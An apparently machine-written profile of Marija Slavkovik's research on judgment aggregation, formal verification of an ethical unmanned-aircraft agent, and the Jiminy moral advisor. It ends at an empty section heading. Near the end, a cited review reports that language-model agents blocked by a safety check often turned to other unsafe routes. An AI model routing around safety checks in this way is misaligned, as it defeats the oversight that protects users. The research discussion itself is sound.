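# Marija Slavkovik: from judgment aggregation in Luxembourg to machine ethics in Bergen

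## The Luxembourg doctorate: combining the judgments of a group

Marija Slavkovik is a computer scientist from Skopje, Macedonia, and a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bergen in Norway. She studies how groups reach joint decisions and how engineers might build machines that act ethically. She completed her doctorate at the University of Luxembourg in January 2012 and then went to the University of Liverpool as a postdoctoral researcher, where she worked on ethical choices by an unmanned aircraft. She arrived in Bergen in June 2013, according to the University of Bergen's *In love with the machines*.

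Before her doctorate, Slavkovik trained in logic and engineering. The University of Bergen's *Research profile* lists a master's degree in computational logic, the branch of computer science that uses formal logic to make programs reason. The Machine Ethics Podcast's *35. Moral reasoning with Marija Slavkovik* also mentions training in control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine or process in a desired state. She then spent four years in Luxembourg studying how to combine the judgments of a group, a problem that draws on economics as much as on computing.

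### Agents, votes and linked questions

In this field, an agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and acts independently on someone's behalf. Several interacting agents, such as a team of search robots, form a multi-agent system. Before they can act together, the agents often have to settle on one view of the situation, and there may be nobody available to choose it for them.

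Economists study the same problem among people under the name social choice theory. Its oldest part is voting, where a group picks a winner from a list of candidates. Judgment aggregation is much newer. Each member answers yes or no to several logically related questions, so some combinations of answers are contradictory. According to Grossi and Pigozzi's *Judgment Aggregation* (2014), it began in philosophy, and computer scientists took it up only later.

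Majority voting, the natural method, can fail here. Suppose three judges must decide whether their court has jurisdiction (p), whether the evidence is sufficient (q) and whether to hold a trial, which the law allows only if both p and q are true.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

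Every judge is consistent, but the court accepts both conditions for a trial and refuses to hold one. *Tutorial on Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, 2013) gives a similar example with three agents that control an air conditioner. Two believe that the temperature is below 16°C, two believe that the air conditioner should be switched off if it is, and two deny that it should be switched off.

Any rule that decides each question separately, however it counts the votes, will break the logical links for some set of answers, unless it does something unacceptable such as copying one member every time. A workable rule therefore has to decide the questions together.

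### Why machines might vote instead of negotiating

Slavkovik defended her thesis on 31 January 2012. Her supervisors were Gabriella Pigozzi and Leendert van der Torre, who later co-authored some of her machine ethics work in Bergen. In *Judgment Aggregation for Multiagent Systems*, Slavkovik (2012) describes the problem as how to design judgment aggregation rules for multi-agent systems and how to choose among them. Computer scientists had already done a good deal to analyse voting, for instance by working out how hard it is to compute a winner, but far fewer had brought methods from social choice into computing. She chose judgment aggregation over voting because it was new and more general, since voting problems can be rewritten as judgment aggregation problems.

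Agents could already reach agreement by negotiating. For Slavkovik, the important difference between negotiation and aggregation is the number of messages. Negotiating agents may exchange offers and arguments any number of times, while in aggregation each agent submits its judgments once and a rule combines them. Robots on a rescue mission may not have time to negotiate, since their options can change before they agree. Negotiation also favors skilled bargainers, so a weak one with good information may lose out.

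Her other examples are more everyday. In one, a robot without a microphone has to rely on conflicting reports from other robots about whether an alarm is ringing and whether that means it should leave the building. In another, a software company collects contradictory feedback from its users, who will never meet to agree on which features to change.

These examples involve two kinds of group, and the distinction runs through the whole thesis:

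- In a hierarchical group, one agent is responsible for the decision and consults the others. It wants the best information it can get, and may give an expert's judgment more weight.
- In a consensual group, nobody is in charge. Members count equally, and the decision should stay as close as possible to what they actually think.

Slavkovik also argues that a rule that works well for people may not work well for machines. Elections are rare and their results last for years, whereas agents need decisions constantly, each one matters less, and a group that notices a mistake can vote again. She infers that agents will have little to gain from voting dishonestly. That is plausible for a team of robots with a common goal, but less so for agents that act for owners with competing interests, because many small distortions can add up.

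### The rescue example

The thesis introduces its rules through a small example in which four agents, named after colours, judge four issues: whether a victim is trapped in a place that is hard to reach (a), whether the victim is conscious (b), whether the victim is lying face up (c), and whether the team should use a rescue harness (d). The team accepts d if and only if it accepts a and at least one of b and c.

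| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | no | yes | yes | no |
| Blue | yes | no | no | no |
| Green | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Orange | yes | no | no | no |

Three of the four accept a, and three reject c and d. They split two against two on b. If the team breaks the tie by accepting b, it must use the harness, which the majority has rejected. Rejecting b would be consistent, but the majority method gives no reason to prefer it.

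One common remedy is the premise-based procedure, in which the group votes only on the premises, here a, b and c, and deduces the conclusion, d, from the results. This also fails in this case, because the group has no decision on b and so cannot deduce anything about d.

A distance-based rule selects the consistent combination of answers that would require the fewest changes in total to the agents' individual answers. The selected combination may be one that no agent submitted.

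| a, b, c, d | Red | Blue | Green | Orange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no, no, no, no | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| no, no, yes, no | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| no, yes, no, no | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| no, yes, yes, no | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| yes, no, no, no | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | **5** |
| yes, no, yes, yes | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| yes, yes, no, yes | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| yes, yes, yes, yes | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

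The winner is "yes, no, no, no", the combination that Blue and Orange submitted. The team concludes that the victim is hard to reach but neither conscious nor face up, and does not use the harness. The method breaks the tie on b based on how the answers fit together.

### Two classes of rules

For consensual groups, Slavkovik developed rules based on minimal change, most of them with Pigozzi, van der Torre and the French computer scientist Jérôme Lang. If the majority's answers are consistent, these rules return them unchanged. Otherwise, they make the smallest change that produces consistent answers. But "smallest" has several reasonable meanings, as a case with 17 voters from the thesis shows.

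| Voters | p and r | p and s | q | p and q | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes (10) | yes (10) | yes (13) | no (11) | yes (10) |

The majority accepts "p and r", which requires p, and it accepts q, but it rejects "p and q", so its answers are inconsistent. A rule that keeps as many majority answers as possible returns two tied solutions, one dropping the yes to q and the other dropping the no to "p and q". A rule that counts the voters behind each answer keeps q, because the majority answers it then retains have 43 supporting votes, against 41 if it drops q. A third rule goes through the majority answers from most to least support and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. It accepts q first, then the no to "p and q", so it must reject "p and r" and "p and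 s", which ten voters accepted. Other rules in this class instead remove voters or change individual votes until the majority's answers are consistent.

Hierarchical groups need something else. An agent there may have no opinion on a question outside its competence, and an expert should count for more on its own subject. Slavkovik therefore extended the distance-based rules, which Pigozzi had brought into judgment aggregation in 2006, in two directions. Agents may answer "undecided", with a value of ½ between 0 for no and 1 for yes, and every single answer carries its own weight. In the simplest version the rule selects the consistent outcome A with the lowest value of

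Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · |A(j) − Jᵢ(j)|

where Jᵢ(j) is agent i's answer to question j and wᵢⱼ is the weight of that answer. Slavkovik and Jamroga, in *Distance-Based Rules for Weighted Judgment Aggregation*, justify the extension on the ground that the existing rules assumed too restricted a setting for computer science.

The table of distances shows the effect of weights. The thesis offers a second reading of the same four issues, in which *a* stands for "software upgrades are affordable", *d* for "recommend modifying the software", and Red is an expert in finance. If Red's no on *a* counts four times, the old winner's total distance rises from 5 to 8, and two outcomes that reject *a* now tie for first place at 7. The group still does not recommend changing the software, but now it holds that the upgrades are unaffordable. This matters if the group has to explain its decision or revise it when prices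 fall.

### What the rules are for

The thesis works out one application for each type of group. For the hierarchical case, Slavkovik drew on studies of firefighters. According to the psychologist Gary Klein's model of rapid decisions, an experienced commander thinks of a typical solution, checks whether a few cues support it, and takes the first solution that passes, without comparing all the options. At a burning house, the cues for simply putting out the fire might be that the building is empty and that the neighbouring buildings are in danger. In Slavkovik's version, the commander is away from the scene, robots on the spot judge whether the cues are present, and the commander aggregates their reports.

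The consensual application concerns group intentions. Earlier models in computer science held that a group intends something only if every member intends it, which is hard for a large, mixed group to achieve. Slavkovik follows the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who requires only that the members agree on a goal and jointly commit to it. In the resulting model, the agents vote on the goal together with the reasons for it. Because the group has recorded its view on the reasons, it can reconsider the goal when one of them turns out to be false.

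### How well the rules behave, and what they cost

A designer needs a basis for choosing among so many rules. Slavkovik compared eight of them on five properties. Seven return the majority's answers whenever those answers are consistent. The exception is a rule that minimizes the largest distance between the group's answers and any one member's. It has none of the five properties, and can even overturn an answer on which every member agrees.

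Of the eight rules, the one that accepts majority answers in order of strength performs best. It always respects unanimous answers, and extra support for an answer the group has already adopted cannot overturn it. But like the other seven, it fails separability, which requires that an answer reached by both halves of a group also be the answer of the whole. This matters in practice because a very large group using a separable rule could split up, process its votes in parts and compare the results.

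The difficulty of computation is the more serious obstacle. Slavkovik and Wojciech Jamroga, a colleague in Luxembourg, studied how hard it is to decide whether a given outcome is among those that a rule selects. For distance rules in general, the problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. Problems in this class can stay hard even for a computer with instant answers to every problem in NP, the class that contains many familiar scheduling and routing puzzles. When the rule adds up the number of disagreements, as in the rescue example, the problem falls to a lower class, Θ₂ᵖ. A computer could then solve it quickly if it could consult an NP solver a small number of times. Allowing "undecided" as an answer does not raise the complexity, though adding weights can.

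The premise-based procedure needs far less computation. It runs in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the number of agents and questions. However, it works only for questions that divide into premises and conclusions, and many do not. Checking in advance that a set of questions is safe for the procedure can be harder than running it. These complexity classes also describe the worst case. Any computer can check the eight combinations that a team faces with four questions like those in the rescue example.

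In 2011 Ganesan, a master's student in Luxembourg, tried judgment aggregation on small humanoid Nao robots, which had to agree on what they were perceiving. The premise-based procedure matched the facts more often than the more elaborate distance-based one. The test covered only simple perceptions, and Slavkovik wanted it repeated with more robots and more questions before drawing conclusions.

In the thesis, Slavkovik assumed that agents can communicate and make joint plans. She also assumed that they all vote honestly, so she did not analyze how a dishonest agent could manipulate the rules. Many of the rules return several tied outcomes, while a group usually needs one, and she left the choice of a tie-breaking method to whoever implements the rule. She also pointed out that the problem of deciding whether a given outcome wins suits people better than machines. People often talk first and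 then check that an emerging consensus has enough support, whereas agents have no prior discussion and must find the outcome from scratch.

### Later work on judgment aggregation

Slavkovik continued this line of research after she left Luxembourg, alongside her newer work on ethics. In 2020 she returned to the question of how much computation it takes to find outcomes, in a paper with Lang, Ronald de Haan and Ulle Endriss, who had sat on her thesis committee. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016), her lecture notes for a European summer school on agent systems, presents judgment aggregation as a generalisation of voting that agents can use to reach consensus. As in her thesis, she warns that the properties lawyers and political scientists want from a rule may be the wrong ones for machines.

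Her more recent papers relax some of the original assumptions. The University of Bergen's page *Marija Slavkovik* lists a 2023 article on egalitarian judgment aggregation, which concerns how fairly an outcome treats individual members. The rule that did worst in her thesis had a similar aim, protecting the unhappiest member, but the five tests she used did not take this into account. She has also worked with Magdalena Ivanovska, now at BI Norwegian Business School, on probabilistic judgment aggregation, in which members can express degrees of belief instead of the yes or no required by the older rules.

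## Liverpool: proving that an aircraft picks the least unethical plan

Between her doctorate and her move to Bergen, Slavkovik was a postdoctoral researcher in Liverpool, where she worked on autonomous systems, machines that choose their own actions. Her colleagues had already used mathematical proof to check that the software of an unmanned aircraft follows the written rules of flying. Together they took up the harder problem of deciding what the aircraft should do when all its remaining options are bad, and proving that it will do it.

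The three colleagues brought different parts of the method. Michael Fisher worked on temporal logic, which deals with statements about what always or eventually happens, and on automatically verifying agent programs, according to the University of Liverpool's *Michael Fisher*. Louise Dennis had helped create Gwendolen, a language for writing agent programs that can be verified this way. Matt Webster, of the Virtual Engineering Centre at Daresbury Laboratory, had worked with Fisher on certifying unmanned aircraft. The projects Reconfigurable Autonomy (2012 to 2016) and Trustworthy Robotic Assistants (2013 to 2016), both listed under Fisher's name in the University of Liverpool's *Projects*, provided part of the money.

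### Programs with readable reasons

The group programmed its aircraft as a BDI agent, named for the beliefs, desires and intentions it stores as data. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term aims, and intentions are the aims it is currently pursuing. A programmer also supplies plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. For example, one take-off plan has the agent follow its route if its beliefs include having a route and working brakes. When the brakes fail, the condition is false and the plan is no longer available.

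The agent makes only the high-level decisions and leaves the steering to conventional control software, which aviation authorities already know how to assess. A proof can therefore focus on the agent.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. The group used model checking, which examines every state that a model of the program can reach. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis gives the example of a robot with two rules: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow a path if it believes there is one. Its sensors can report an obstacle, a path, both or neither. The model checker goes through all four cases to verify that the robot tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The proof does not cover whether the obstacle is real or whether the wheels respond.

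The group's model checker, AJPF, checks the code the agent will actually run before the machine is in operation, so the check does not slow the machine down. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends BDI agents for this reason and gives Gwendolen and AJPF as its example.

### Ranking the wrongs

Regulators who certify an ordinary aircraft take the pilot's ethics for granted. They assume that the pilot does not intend murder and will break the Rules of the Air if a life depends on it. They cannot assume this of software, but engineers can inspect software and build it to meet a requirement. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a 2013 paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, proposed an ethical requirement and a way to check that software meets it.

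An earlier design for military aircraft, by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, used an "ethical governor" that vetoes any plan it classifies as unethical. A veto doesn't help much when every plan does some harm. The Liverpool agent may therefore violate an ethical concern, but only if it has no better choice.

The paper's sample list has four general concerns: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, and do not damage property. An ethical policy ranks them by how bad each violation is, with harm to people the worst. Since the same movement can be harmless in the air and dangerous on the ground, the designer translates the general concerns into specific ones for each phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing. Each specific concern gets a number, with higher numbers for more serious violations.

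The team built this into a version of Gwendolen called Ethan, which makes a decision as follows:

1. The agent first uses its ordinary plans. The team assumed that these were ethical and already verified against the Rules of the Air.
2. If no plan applies, or those it has tried are not working, the agent sends its goal and the relevant concerns to a separate planner.
3. The planner returns new plans and labels each one with the concerns it may violate.
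4. The agent sets aside any plan it has already tried for this goal and selects the most ethical of the rest.

The agent does not send the ranking itself, so the planner never learns its ethical policy.

Of two plans, the agent prefers the one whose gravest possible violation has the lower rank. If these ranks are equal, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank, and if those numbers are equal too, it moves down to the next rank. The printed definition, apparently by mistake, compares one plan's violations with each other instead of with the other plan's, but the worked examples follow the rule as described here. The rule resembles one that accepts majority answers in order of strength, which did best in Slavkovik's thesis.

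Under this rule, one grave violation outweighs any number of lesser ones. The rule also ignores degree and probability, so a remote chance of hitting another aircraft counts as much as a near certainty. This keeps the comparison simple enough to verify, but it could lead to strange choices. Dennis lists reasoning about risk and uncertainty among the topics still to explore.

### Three emergencies

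The team tested Ethan on three cases developed with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, the brakes fail as the unmanned aircraft lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the right-hand side. The concerns are damage to the unmanned aircraft (rank 1), collision with airport hardware (2), collision with people (3) and collision with a manned aircraft (4).

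| Route | Concerns it may violate | Gravest rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | own aircraft (1), airport hardware (2) | **2** |
| Turn right | own aircraft (1), people (3) | 3 |
| Continue straight on | manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

The agent turns left. Going straight on would violate only one concern, but it is the gravest. The label for the right turn omits the runway lights on that side. This doesn't change the outcome, but it shows how much the method depends on the labels, which are the agent's only information about what a route might damage.

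When the aircraft runs low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site, the planner offers a field with power lines, a field with people and an empty public road. The agent rules out the field with people because hitting them has the highest rank, 5. The other two options both risk damage to critical infrastructure, at rank 4, but the field with power lines also risks a collision, at rank 3, so the agent lands on the road.

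In the remaining case an intruder flies head-on at the aircraft. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, which the agent tries without success. It then has three new plans:

- Turn left, which breaks the rule about turning right (rank 2).
- Make an emergency landing, which may break the 500-feet rule (2) and cause collisions with objects on the ground (3) and with an aircraft (4).
- Return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft (4).

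The agent turns left. When the intruder matches that turn too, the agent returns to base rather than making an emergency landing, because both options carry the same most serious risk and the landing adds two others.

### What the proof covers

The team used the intruder case for verification. It allowed the intruder to appear or disappear at any point and each plan to succeed or fail, so the model checker had to consider every order in which the agent might try the plans. The team then checked one property for each concern. For a collision with an aircraft, written φ₄, the property is

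□ (B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

where □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes". In words, whenever the agent believes that its selected plan risks a collision with an aircraft, it also believes that every untried plan does. The other three properties are similar, but allow the untried plans to violate any of several concerns that are at least as serious. AJPF explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds to prove each property on a desktop computer.

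The four properties cover the comparison of gravest violations but not the tie-breaks, so an agent that preferred the emergency landing to the return to base would still satisfy all four. Dennis and colleagues point out that further properties of the same kind could establish that the agent always selects the most ethical plan.

Even a complete set of properties would be relative to what the agent believes. If a sensor misses the person beside the runway, or the planner labels a route wrongly, the agent can make a disastrous choice without violating any of the properties. The proof also takes the ethical policy as given. People outside the system choose and rank the agent's ethical concerns, and the paper does not say who those people should be.

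The team hard-coded the prototype's plans for each case instead of building a general planner, and left open whether the method would scale to larger systems. It also assumed that the designer knows every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If two contexts overlap, their rankings may not combine into a single one. One might place damage to the aircraft below harm to animals, and the other might place it below damage to power lines, leaving the agent with no way to compare harm to animals with damage to power lines. For unknown contexts, the team suggested that a separate agent could represent each place and tell an arriving aircraft what would count as harm there.

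### The journal version and the award

The journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), appeared after Slavkovik had moved to Bergen. It states the result with a necessary qualification, that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

The verification also became more general. For the 2016 paper, the team replaced the emergency planner with a component that generates plans at random, each labelled with some combination of concerns, and the model checker went through all the combinations. This tests the selection rule on more than three plans written for one emergency. In her talk, Dennis describes another check on the aircraft, in which the plans and their consequences stay fixed but their availability varies. It confirmed that the aircraft landed on a road only when no field was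 available. All of these checks still depend on the plans being labelled correctly.

In 2024 NORA, Norway's research consortium for artificial intelligence, named the article its "Publication of the Decade". The jury praised it for "pioneering the formal verification of ethics in AI, an essential yet underexplored area", and noted its 238 citations on Google Scholar, according to the University of Bergen's *Awarded for the AI research article of the decade*. Slavkovik stressed that the winning article was the work of a team, and said that even fast-moving fields build on earlier research.

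### Further work with Dennis

Slavkovik and Dennis continued to work together, and in 2018 they published *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, a survey of machine ethics, the study of whether and how to automate moral reasoning. They distinguish machines whose designers settle the moral questions in advance from machines that make moral judgments themselves. They prefer the first kind where possible, because engineers can evaluate the choices before the machine is in use. They reserve explicit moral reasoning for surroundings too complex or unpredictable for designers to settle those questions beforehand. Ethan follows the same division, since it reasons about ethics only when its ordinary plans run out.

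They also note that researchers in the field assume, usually without saying so, that the ethical reasoner will receive the complex and sometimes subtle information it needs. They regard techniques for obtaining that information as a key open research area.

One system in the survey is a robot that simulates the consequences of its actions, including what nearby people will do, so that it can intercept someone heading for danger. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied the Liverpool approach to this robot, modelling it on a five-by-five grid and calculating the probability of a rescue. The results differed greatly from those of experiments with the robot, largely because the modelled surroundings did not match the real ones.

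Sound reasoning can also produce absurd results if the policy is badly written. Dennis gives an example from work with Fisher and others, in which a smart home will not evacuate its residents from a fire. Its policy counts people leaving the house as a small harm, and its moral principle forbids it to intend any harm, even as a means to safety. She therefore recommends that engineers check that the program follows its policy, check that it meets overriding safety and legal requirements, and test it on particular cases where people know the right answer. Dennis and Fisher have since questioned whether asking stakeholders for their values is enough to guarantee that such a system is correct.

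### Newer rules and language models

Researchers have recently varied both the rules and when a machine checks them. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) use model checking on actions classed as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) enforce ethical rules while the robot is running. Their example, a care robot for patients with diabetes, has nine rules on matters such as when to encourage a patient and when to suspend an exercise session and call a nurse. People can add or remove rules as circumstances change, which Ethan's fixed policy does not allow.

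Agents built on large language models are harder to verify because they do not choose from a list of plans with readable conditions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report to which Dennis and Fisher contributed, describes a compromise between symbolic agents, which are often easier to verify, and systems that learn, which usually scale better. Some designs try to combine the two. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which developers write the plans in a restricted form of English and a language model judges whether a plan's condition follows from the agent's beliefs. The plans remain readable, but plan selection, the step that the Liverpool team verified in its own agents, depends on a learned model.

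Researchers can apply model checking directly to a language model if the task is small enough. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that turns each state of a task, such as a taxi's position, fuel and passenger, into a prompt. The tool records the model's choice and builds the set of states those choices can reach. The method covers only decisions based on the current state, but many practical agents rely on a long history.

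Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for a language-model agent's whole task. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In a study of agents that carry out transactions, a safety check stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still finished fewer than 5% of tasks without an error or a safety violation, because they turned to other unsafe routes. The reviewers consider the evidence for most of their main findings very weak, since each rests on one or two studies.

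A more promising option is to leave the language model unverified and verify a small program that chooses among its proposals. In *Formal Raising* (2026), which cites the 2016 paper, Drechsler and Plump rank ethical properties much as Ethan does. If an attacker asks where someone is, for example, their program chooses a lie over an answer that endangers a life. If two options tie at every level, it reports that the policy cannot decide, so that a person can step in. Drechsler and Plump think verifying the internals of an arbitrary language model is unrealistic with current techniques, and propose specifying the parts around it, such as its use of tools and its safety-critical decisions.

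Ethan already had this structure, since nobody verified its planner, and a language model could replace the planner. A person or another system would still have to label the proposals correctly. Drechsler and Plump's program can reject an option labelled manipulative, but it cannot read a conversation and tell whether the label is correct.

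## Bergen research: whose morals should a machine follow

The Liverpool team left open who should write the ethical policy that its aircraft followed. Slavkovik took up this question in Bergen. A manufacturer, a government and a user may each want a machine to behave differently, and each has some claim to be heard. Her work there deals with how to combine their views and whether doing so can settle a moral question.

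### The Dagstuhl seminar

In 2016 Slavkovik, Fisher, the philosopher Christian List and the roboticist Alan Winfield organized a week-long seminar called "Engineering Moral Agents" at Schloss Dagstuhl, a retreat for computer scientists in south-west Germany. The guests included pioneers of machine ethics such as Susan and Michael Anderson and James Moor, as Winfield (2016) recalls in *Engineering Moral Agents*. Some of the organizers later held a seminar on whether robots will behave ethically and whether people can trust them, according to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl Seminar 19171*.

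The participants compared two ways of building a moral machine. Engineers can constrain it with written rules or train it on examples of good and bad decisions. *Engineering Moral Machines*, by Fisher, List and colleagues, reports that disagreement among people is a problem for both approaches. Nobody has a complete formal version of common-sense morality to supply the rules, and even moral philosophers dispute the right answers needed for the training examples. The participants also worried that a manufacturer who builds in one moral code may impose one culture's morality on another.

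Unlike people, who can have their own reasons to behave well, a machine always gets its reasons from outside. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, a position paper from the seminar with Slavkovik as corresponding author, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) name three main sources of a machine's ethics: designers, users and regulators. They suggest that regulators set general standards, designers add stricter codes of their own, and users enter personal preferences. They find no clear method for writing all this down in a form that both machines and people can use, and they do not explain what a machine should do when the sources conflict.

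### Jiminy, a council of stakeholders

Slavkovik's main proposal for handling such conflicts is Jiminy, a software component that gives a machine moral advice. It is named after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. She designed it with Beishui Liao of Zhejiang University and Leendert van der Torre, one of her thesis supervisors.

No company or government can answer questions from every device it has a stake in, so each stakeholder writes norms in advance. Norms are rules about what should happen in a given situation. Jiminy builds arguments that apply one or more norms to the facts to reach a conclusion. One argument can attack another by contradicting its conclusion, one of its assumptions or a step in its reasoning.

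*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre 2019, first released in 2018) uses the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The family's norms are to alert the parents and, once they know, not to alert the police. The manufacturer's norms protect customers' privacy unless the law requires a report. The law's norms require a call to the police. The teenager's argument is that smoking for medical reasons is not illegal, but an observation that the smoking is recreational defeats it.

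This leaves two sets of arguments, one for calling the police and one against. The 2018 design chooses between them using a ranking of values in which legality comes first, so the house calls the police. The result also depends on how the program compares sets of values. Calling the police wins if the program compares the highest value in each set, but the options tie if it compares the lowest, because both sets include health, which comes last. Liao and colleagues expected certification authorities to supply the ranking, but listed its origin as an open challenge. They also worried that a user who writes norms after seeing everyone else's could gain an unfair advantage.

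The journal version, *The Jiminy Advisor* by Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), drops the fixed ranking of values because people may never agree on one. It resolves dilemmas in three steps and uses priorities among stakeholders only in the last. Pere Pardo of the University of Luxembourg joined the team for this version.

### The smart speaker

The main example in the journal version is a smart speaker that records its users and picks up signs of a serious danger to society. Its maker is registered in Norway. The stakeholders have supplied six norms:

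| Stakeholder | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Law | the company made the speaker | comply with the law |
| Law | the company does business in Norway | comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation |
| User | the speaker collects user data | protect privacy |
| User | the speaker finds a threat | report it |
| Manufacturer | the speaker finds a threat | collect data without permission |
| Manufacturer | the company is registered in Norway | this counts as doing business there |

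Unlike the others, the last norm classifies a fact instead of requiring an action. Norms can also grant permissions, which override obligations.

The designers must also list which conclusions conflict. Here, protecting privacy conflicts with complying with the law, collecting data without permission and reporting the threat. Collecting data without permission also conflicts with complying with the law and with the GDPR. Some conflicts are one-way. For example, the argument for privacy defeats the argument for reporting, but not vice versa.

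A set of arguments is acceptable if none of its members defeats another and it defeats every outside argument that defeats one of its members. In this example, Jiminy looks for acceptable sets that it cannot enlarge without making them unacceptable. If these sets contain conflicting obligations, there is a dilemma.

Taken separately, the stakeholders disagree completely. The law's norms recommend complying with the law, the manufacturer's recommend collecting data, and the user's recommend protecting privacy. Jiminy then proceeds as follows:

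1. **Relate the arguments.** Jiminy puts all the arguments together and works out which defeat which. Two acceptable sets remain: collect data and report the threat, or protect privacy. Complying with the law has dropped out.
2. **Combine the norms.** The manufacturer's norm about registration and the law's norm about the GDPR now form a new argument, which neither stakeholder's norms could produce alone. There are now three acceptable sets: comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat; collect data and report the threat; or comply with the GDPR and protect privacy.
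3. **Apply priorities.** Jiminy has norms of its own for ranking stakeholders. The law outranks the manufacturer when a device collects data. It outranks the user when the device has found a threat, but otherwise the user outranks the law. Only one set survives: comply with the law and the GDPR, and report the threat.

Combining the norms made this dilemma worse, but it resolves a variation in which the law permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect privacy, instead of requiring them to follow the GDPR. This permission overrides the user's demand for privacy, so the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat. Jiminy can reach this result without priorities.

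In the main example, the speaker follows the GDPR, a data protection regulation, while rejecting the protection of privacy. This odd result occurs because the list of conflicts opposes privacy to compliance with the law but not to compliance with the GDPR. The example is only an illustration, but it shows how much depends on this list, which all the stakeholders have to share.

The steps may also fail to produce a single answer. In that case Jiminy could let the machine choose freely, or pass on the obligations from a largest possible group of sets that do not conflict. Liao and colleagues leave the choice open because the right response may depend on the machine and the situation. The analysis may also take too long, since the number of candidate sets can grow exponentially from one step to the next. They suggest that a self-driving car begin with the simplest analysis and improve its answer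 until it has to act.

### Why Jiminy does not count votes

Liao and colleagues reject majority rule at the outset, although Slavkovik's earlier work on group decisions might suggest a vote among the stakeholders. They also reject any rule that always puts the law first. They do not argue for these choices at length, but their other requirements help explain them. They want stakeholders to give reasons and not just a yes or no, and they want the machine to explain its decision to people who have not seen each other's norms. A vote count does not provide such an explanation, but Jiminy can report, for example, that it rejected privacy because the argument for complying with the law defeated it, and that the law had priority because the speaker had found a threat.

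There may also be no majority, as in the speaker example, where the stakeholders start with three different answers. In the smart home, two of the three oppose calling the police, so a vote would reverse the outcome. The rules in Slavkovik's thesis could take account of reasons as well as conclusions and give some answers more weight, but somebody would still have to choose the voters and the weights.

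Liao and colleagues present definitions, proofs and worked examples. They wrote the norms in the examples themselves, and they do not report a working program or a trial with real manufacturers, regulators or users. It is therefore unknown whether stakeholders could write usable norms for situations they must foresee. Liao and colleagues accept that some situations will be missed, and compare this to the law, which legislators amend when new dangers appear.

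### When everyone approves the wrong rules

Two of Slavkovik's Liverpool colleagues have since argued that a program still needs checking after stakeholders have approved it. Because many ethical dilemmas have no agreed answer, some researchers ask stakeholders for their values, write these into the program and have the stakeholders sign off on the result. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) use a mistake in their own work to argue that this process does not make the program correct by construction.

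The mistake was that the smart home would not evacuate its residents from a fire. In the 2024 paper's version, the developers treated lighting as a small harm because it uses electricity. They gave it a value of −1 and the residents' safety a value of +10. At night the residents could leave only if the lights were on, so the lighting was a means to their safety. The program followed the Catholic doctrine of double effect, which does not allow even a small harm as a means, so it ruled out the evacuation.

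The numbers look sensible, and most people would probably have approved them. The developers had not foreseen the result and could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a later consequence of the lights being on, rather than as a means to the evacuation.

They do not discuss Jiminy, and this failure would not carry over to it directly, because Jiminy's norms connect situations to duties without adding up values or tracing causes. But the general objection still applies. A stakeholder can read and approve its own norms without foreseeing what they will imply when combined with everyone else's. The manufacturer in the speaker example wrote that registration in Norway counts as doing business there, which led to an argument against its own wish to collect data.

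Dennis and Fisher's remedy is again to check the reasoning and to test the rules on particular scenarios. Liao and colleagues have done part of the checking by proving that the obligations in any one acceptable set are consistent with each other, but they have not tested the rules on scenarios. Jiminy's norms are public and readable, which makes such tests easier to design, and its explanations could help people find the norm responsible for a bad result. The tests would still have to be run before the machine is in use.

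### Moral and social aggregation

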